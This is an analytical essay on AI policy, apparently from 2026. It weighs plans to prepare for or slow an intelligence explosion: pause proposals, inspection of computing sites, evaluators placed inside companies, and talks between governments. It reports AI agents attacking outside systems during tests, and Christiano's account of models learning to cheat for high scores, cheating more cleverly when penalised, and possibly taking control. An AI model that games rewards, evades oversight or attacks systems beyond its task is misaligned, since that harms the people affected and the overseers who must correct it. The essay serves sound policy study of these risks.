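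Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would leave these problems to it. If it does not share human aims it will take over, and if it does, it can solve everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons why this is wrong:

- **Some dangers come first.** A small group could seize a country with less advanced AI, and any superintelligence that followed might then work for them.
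- **Some measures take years.** Negotiating a treaty, training officials or replacing a poor leader may take almost as long with superintelligent help.
- **Some agreements become impossible.** Rivals may agree to share power only while neither knows who will win.

To make the last reason more exact, suppose a country values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so the whole is worth 1 and a fifth is worth about 0.45. It then prefers a guaranteed fifth to an all-or-nothing gamble if it thinks its chance of winning is below about 45%. A country that thinks it has a 60% chance will refuse the deal. Public measurements of who is ahead could therefore make this kind of agreement harder to reach, a drawback rarely addressed in plans for more transparency.

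MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prepare selectively. They see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much better, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology until later too. Their priorities include rules on the rights of digital beings and on resources in space.

But a rule made early, when little is known, can remain in force after people know more. The last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a mistake in its successor could last as long. Narayanan and Kapoor write that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that much of the future is unforeseeable, so they also recommend general improvements in decision-making, such as AI tools that check claims and make forecasts, and secure access to the best models for civil servants. A fixed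 review date would make their more specific rules less risky.

### GovAI's recommendations

On 28 September 2026, the British research organisation GovAI published a summary of the paper by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues that estimated how much automated research could speed up AI progress. Press reports that day covered the same paper. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* also lists as authors Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the economist Anton Korinek.

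Advocates of preparing for an intelligence explosion reason that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI R&D, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The automated researchers would help build better successors, and this feedback might overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. People could lose oversight of the research, and a small lead over competitors could become decisive.

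The feedback is the least certain step, because the economic evidence does not show whether it is strong enough to sustain itself. But the concern about oversight does not depend on the feedback. If AI systems did the work of millions of researchers, people would struggle to check it even if progress were slow.

GovAI recommends that governments find out what is happening by placing auditors inside the companies and requiring reports on the pace of progress, the extent of automation, how R&D money is spent and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. It also recommends developing ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, including safety conditions for further development, a speed limit on capability growth, isolated computer networks and the power to stop dangerous experiments. Finally, it recommends emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological attacks, job losses and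 loss of control over AI.

Some of these measures are closer to ready than others. A government could write an emergency plan within months, but Anthropic doubted that it could move its most sensitive work to isolated networks within one to two years. A speed limit would need much more precise measurements than METR's, so the reports and auditors would have to come first.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably call a speed limit extraordinary, a word they use for measures that act on anticipated harm, burden people who are not directly responsible for it or bypass normal democratic procedures. A speed limit would act on anticipated harm, but a legislature could pass it in the usual way. Developers are not directly responsible when a criminal causes harm with their product, but they are when they lose control of their own research systems, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restrictions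 is weaker in the case that worries GovAI most.

### What METR's finding means for each programme

METR found that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. This supports part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, because it is evidence that AI can already speed up research in at least one field. But the speed-up may be smaller in drug development, because drug companies have to wait for patients to respond and can't test as many ideas on computers as an AI company can.

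The finding is also compatible with slow diffusion in the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to play a gradually larger part in AI development, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins, and METR found that people were still in charge. But AI developers are an exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation for slow diffusion. Anthropic could use its unreleased models in its own work without waiting for customers to reorganise or a regulator to approve a product.

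People who already expected an explosion saw little reason to change their minds. thezvi made only minor changes to his forecast after reading the report, and thinks anyone who made major changes had been wrong before. Because the finding fits both views, a government needs other signals to decide which programme to follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest watching how quickly people adopt AI for tasks where errors are serious. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing that the explosion has begun once AI has automated, for example, 50% of machine-learning researchers' labour. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, wants to plan for both possibilities and proposes five tests for telling them apart:

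- whether simple trends still predict AI performance;
- whether AI systems materially improve themselves without human oversight;
- whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm;
- whether compute, energy and data still limit progress;
- whether labour markets, schools and laws can adapt within years.

METR's evidence indicates that people still oversee the research, so the self-improvement test does not yet show a break with the past. The other tests cannot trigger anything until they include numbers.

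The redactions in METR's report illustrate another dispute, over whether companies should share knowledge about AI. Anthropic wants to keep its methods from competitors, which extends the reasoning for restricting powerful AI to knowledge about it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies have such expertise, only their researchers can do safety research that needs deep access. Publishing everything could speed up a race, but giving outside evaluators confidential access would partly address both concerns.

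### Ten thousand flaws and a few months to fix them

Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, is a practical test of resilience. Somebody still has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and release it. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fix. Narayanan and Kapoor call the project important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies often lack the staff to defend themselves.

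Defenders have limited time to fix the flaws that closed models find, because open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months at most, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Once an open-weight model can find the same flaws, its developer cannot stop attackers from using it.

Suppose that defenders know of 10,000 flaws, software makers repair 500 a week, and a hospital that uses all the affected software installs each repair eight weeks after its release. An open model with the same skill arrives after four months, or about 17 weeks. By then the hospital has installed only the repairs released in the first nine weeks, which fix 4,500 of the 10,000 flaws. The table shows what would help.

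| Change to the example | Flaws still open at the hospital when the open model arrives |
|---|---|
| None | 5,500 |
| Defenders find the flaws twice as fast | 5,500 |
| The hospital installs repairs after four weeks | 3,500 |
| The open model arrives four weeks later | 3,500 |
| Software makers repair 1,000 flaws a week | 1,000 |
| They repair 1,000 a week and the hospital installs them after four weeks | 0 |

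Installing repairs four weeks sooner helps this hospital as much as delaying the open model by four weeks, and the hospital can do it without controlling what anyone else releases. The example is crude, because attackers cannot exploit every flaw and may find different ones. Releasing a repair also endangers users who have not installed it, because attackers can compare the program before and after the repair to find the flaw.

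If the frontier stopped advancing on the day Mythos Preview found the flaws, the open model would still arrive. With the example's figures unchanged, the hospital would install the last repair in week 28 and be exposed for 11 weeks. After that, a plateau would favour defenders, who could work through the flaws that models of that level can find. If capability kept growing and a better model found another 10,000 flaws every 17 weeks, software makers would have to repair about 590 a week to keep up. At 500 a week, their backlog would grow by 1,500 every 17 weeks. AI that writes reliable repairs could help them work faster, but people would still have to test and install the repairs.

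Other dangers would persist if AI plateaued. As training got cheaper, more people could afford to train models that are dangerous today. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people using ordinary AI for their own ends, and they list mass surveillance, inequality, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. A company or government could cause all of these without a better model.

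### Shared measures and the conflict over access

The table sorts the main proposals, counting GovAI's with early preparation.

| Support | Measures |
|---|---|
| Both programmes | More information for governments; AI tools or expertise for officials; defences against biological attack; international cooperation; limits on concentrated power |
| Mainly resilience | Bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws, beyond technology companies; support for a free press and fair labour markets; several regulators instead of one |
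| Mainly early preparation | Rules for digital beings and resources in space; agreements to share power; a speed limit on capability growth |
| In conflict | Open release of powerful models; licences to build them; a large lead for one country or alliance |

Both programmes are meant to stop a few people from gaining too much power, but by different means. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open models. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many people to have access to advanced AI, though not to knowledge such as how to design a biological weapon. But they also suggest that the US and its allies could build a lead large enough to let them slow down during the most dangerous period. That would concentrate power first and rely on a promise to share it later, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such a promise would be very hard to make credible.

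Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes. But a government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so this policy needs a way to tell before a model's release that it is time to change course, and they do not propose one.

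The conflict is smaller if a restriction is temporary. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary tests before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. A developer could give a new model to software makers and hospitals first, then release it widely once they had installed most of the urgent fixes. The delay would need an end date, since an open model would arrive within months anyway. A short delay is probably better than immediate release or permanent licensing under the minimax-regret rule, as long as defenders use the time.

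Biological knowledge is different, because society cannot fix the weaknesses it exposes within a few months. Governments could screen DNA orders whatever they decide about AI models. MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose stockpiling protective equipment and installing ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. These measures would help against natural pandemics too.

Many resilience measures need to start early even if AI spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to improve their defences. A president can restrict a company's product much faster. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger may therefore only have time to restrict access.

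## Proposals to slow frontier development

Slower progress at the frontier would give governments more time to build resilience and prepare early. Developers could slow down now, for example by delaying training runs. Or governments could build the ability to slow development later, by agreeing on rules and learning to check what rivals are doing while development continues at full speed. Slowing now delays AI's benefits immediately. Building the ability to slow later sacrifices much less, but it will not help if dangerous models arrive before it is ready.

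### Four proposals

In the Anthropic Institute's June essay, Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. A credible pause, they write, needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they leave all three open. One company could pause immediately by itself, but they think this would mainly change who was in the lead.

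On 28 July, employees of frontier developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. It had 1,224 signatories on the first day, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), so a company could endorse the letter without delaying anything. This may partly explain why two competitors did.

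Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow down now because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer and agents have attacked systems outside their tests. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but that researchers could now use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. He proposes evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments, with training continuing throughout.

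*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, outlines a law. One of its five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The law would bar a new frontier model from helping to develop more capable models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed of the four plans. It presents a scenario and recommends a policy called Plan A. In the scenario, the US and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI R&D. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The deal rests partly on "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase is modelled on nuclear deterrence and suggests that a country breaking the deal would risk losing its data centres.

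| | Conditional pause | Employees' letter | Amodei's pacing | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Not set; other developers must also slow down | None | None for pacing overall; each new frontier model starts a waiting period | A US–China deal |
| Parties | Leading developers in several countries | The US government and foreign partners | Anthropic, then developers in democracies, then other countries | The US and China, then others |
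| What stops | Some or all frontier development | Nothing yet | New models' work on their successors, for 60–90 days | The secret race; companies scale up slowly together |
| Check | Systems that nobody has built yet | Tools that the effort would develop | Evaluators inside companies | Public research and inspection |
| End | Not set | Not set | Each wait expires unless extended; no end date for pacing overall | Superintelligence in 2040 |

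None of the four proposals specifies a measured level of danger that would trigger a general slowdown. An earlier proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, does so by having developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. But such tests often give uncertain results near the threshold, as Anthropic found with its threshold for AI R&D.

Whether to start with American regulation or the international deal is also open to dispute. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that starting with regulation may be better, although its own scenario starts with the deal. A domestic law needs no foreign inspectors, but it does not slow developers abroad.

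### Checking that others have slowed down

Favaro and Clark compare the problem with arms control. The US and the Soviet Union learned to verify limits on missiles, but the infrastructure and the trust took decades to build. Training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos.

The first task is to find the large computing sites. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. It performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, which gives the following figures.

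| Size of a 100-day run (operations) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 430 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 43 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

A government could detect the largest training site by its power supply, cooling equipment and chip purchases, but the smallest training run would fit inside an ordinary building. A developer could also spread a large run over several smaller sites, although slow connections between them would make training less efficient.

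Inspectors then have to establish what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Reinforcement learning makes these uses harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which from outside looks like answering customers' requests. Inspectors therefore could not distinguish the two by power use alone.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the frontier companies of both countries. They would have broad physical access, and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and data on computer use. The article argues that governments could start this low-tech approach without waiting years for tools that verify computing work while keeping its content secret. The main obstacle would then be political, because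 each government would have to let its rival's inspectors read its leading companies' secrets.

Inspectors also have to detect work that a company hides from them. Suppose a company runs 10,000 computing jobs a week, 20 of them forbidden, and inspectors examine 50 at random. They have about a 10% chance of finding a forbidden job in one week and a 93% chance over six months, assuming they recognise a forbidden job when they see it. But if time horizons double every four months, they almost triple in that time. Sampling jobs cannot find a secret site, so inspectors would also need chip sales records and informants.

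The largest gap in a treaty that freezes the size of training runs is that researchers can keep improving algorithms. Suppose that training compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Without a freeze, the effective compute of the largest run grows 144-fold over two years. With a freeze, it still grows ninefold from better algorithms. If AI agents speed up the research so that efficiency grows ninefold a year, effective compute grows 81-fold despite the freeze, which has then lost much of its effect. Developers could also use all the new methods in one much larger run as soon as the freeze ends.

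Amodei's waiting period deals with part of this problem by restricting which models may do research, regardless of how much compute they use. Plan A deals with it by making the research public, so that it is harder for a company to gain a secret lead. Publication would also give useful methods to anyone outside the deal. Anthropic cited the same danger when it removed evidence from METR's report.

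### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies during a test in July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Several other partial pauses followed at both companies. The table draws mainly on the companies' statements and press reports.

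| Developer and date | What it stopped | Duration | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Preparation of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests; riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Other development; it released a new model on 1 September |
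| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Its agents were doing research tasks in October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training | At least six weeks, until January | It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |

A single developer can therefore stop a chosen kind of work within days and keep it stopped for weeks. However, Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models even as they paused some training. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, but a company can still use an unreleased model in research.

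Anthropic's November delay differs from the others because no incident triggered it. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's second essay, the company will extend the delay if its security and alignment work has not progressed enough by January. Anthropic is also holding back further frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse, and has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. Safety research is exempt.

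The direct cost of such a delay can be modest. If a developer leaves 100,000 chips idle for six weeks and each costs $2 an hour, it loses about $200 million, or less if it uses some of them for other work. The loss of competitive position may matter more. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it.

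Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. The rise is weak evidence about the delay's cost, because Anthropic had already disclosed most of the delay in its prospectus, and shareholders may have hoped that a law would slow its competitors too.

Competitors kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. A voluntary pause can still improve safety at the company that pauses, but it slows frontier development overall only if that company is well ahead or others also pause.

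### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first step was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic almost as employees do, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying these evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. For example, they could see whether a paused training run had really stopped.

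During the negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, Reuters reported in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

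Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the first, evaluators study a narrow question and need permission to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic can remove certain details, but the evaluators can object in public. METR has the third level, with similar publication rights and wider access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, began at the first level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

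Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Architecture matters for a slowdown because changing it is one way to get more capability from the same compute. An evaluator could confirm that a large training run had stopped without knowing how much better the next one would be. Around the beginning of December, thezvi concluded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers had let evaluators in but had not given them the full access they had promised.

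Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But the companies still choose their evaluators. A government that relied on these evaluators to enforce a limit on the pace of AI development would need to appoint them itself, or at least prevent a company from replacing evaluators who criticize it.

### What a slowdown would do on each trajectory

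If AI were about to plateau anyway, a pause would mostly delay benefits. On the curve with a 200-hour ceiling at the beginning of this reference, time horizons reach 161 hours after two years. With a one-year pause, they would reach that level after three. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so people can die because of a one-year delay even if AI eventually reaches the same level. A pause would give defenders more time to repair the flaws that existing models find, but the plateau would also give them time without a pause.

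A pause would have a larger effect under human-directed compounding. If horizons double every four months, a six-month pause leaves them about a third as long as they would otherwise have been. Researchers could use that time to study today's models, which already show some of the behaviour they worry about. The gain would shrink if developers kept improving algorithms during the pause and caught up afterwards.

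A pause could come too late if recursive self-improvement begins first. In Plan A, the deal comes in 2029, only a year before AI would otherwise have automated AI R&D. If that automation came in 2028 instead, the deal would have to restrain systems that were already building their successors.

Waiting periods are less disruptive when models improve slowly, which is also when they are less necessary. If new models are barely better than old ones, a company loses little by keeping them out of research for three months, since the older models can continue the work. If AI can build a successor in two weeks, and each model needs its predecessor's help, there could be 26 generations a year without a wait. Because the wait adds to the building time, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day period would cut this to 13, while a legally required wait would cut it to about 5 at 60 days or about 3.5 at 90 days.

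Such a limit could still fail if a company presented a large advance as a series of updates, none of which counted as a new frontier model, or if an older model discovered a much better algorithm during the wait. A regulator would need to define the limit by the total change in capability since the last wait.

### Christiano's case for slowing now

Paul Christiano argued in three lectures in November that developers should probably slow down immediately. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and previously led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, but spoke only for himself. He thinks there is a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years. He puts the risk at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but hopes the actual risk is much lower because they won't do so.

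Christiano argues that because developers reward models for high scores, the models learn to want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He also expects automated research to bring much faster progress within a year or two, so models with these habits could soon become far more capable. In his view, the July incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, although the agents involved did not regard people as obstacles or try to take over completely.

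Christiano admits that no quantitative model or comparable past event supports his probabilities, but his conclusion depends less on the exact figure than on timing. He wants developers to slow down until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. In the earlier example of warning time, horizons that double every four months grow from 12 to 2,000 hours in about 30 months. If a slowdown lengthened the doubling time to six months, that growth would take 44 months. A government would then have 14 more months to build an inspection system, which could make a stricter slowdown possible.

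An immediate slowdown would have to begin before anyone could verify it internationally, and it would fall first on American developers. Amodei estimates that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a long slowdown by American companies alone could eliminate it.

### Objections from opposite sides

President Trump dismissed Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker. He has also said that the US will not be "putting on brakes". If the lead in AI decides which country is most powerful, any delay that a rival doesn't match is dangerous. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but a weaker one to a verified agreement that slows both countries. Amodei also wants to preserve the American lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Those restrictions could give the US time for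 a short domestic delay, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that a joint slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says that companies should police themselves without needing permission or forming a cartel. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. Companies can act alone, as Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI did, but each of them chose what to stop and when to resume. Zuckerberg's reference to a cartel raises a real legal difficulty, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason.

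Other critics distrust the regulators or the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how to control the officials who would have the power to stop AI. He also fears that the leading companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, doubted that research would slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. This would reduce misuse, but AI could still speed up AI research inside the companies.

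Some legislators consider the proposal too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Unlike a waiting period, a ban would not expire, but officials would have to recognise such a system before anyone finished building it.

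### Talks between governments

On 28 September, several heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They want an international institution to govern AI. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, welcomed the call as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies cannot manage the risks of AI alone. He works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He also asks governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, and to pay for hardware that could verify a deal between the US and China.

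Three days earlier, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, which Beijing calls simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange no later than November. An incident channel could prevent one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but neither side has to slow down or admit inspectors.

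IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. The two governments could start by listing their largest computing sites and holding a trial inspection at one company in each country. They could run the trial before agreeing on any limit, and it would show how much inspectors need to see for either side to believe their findings.
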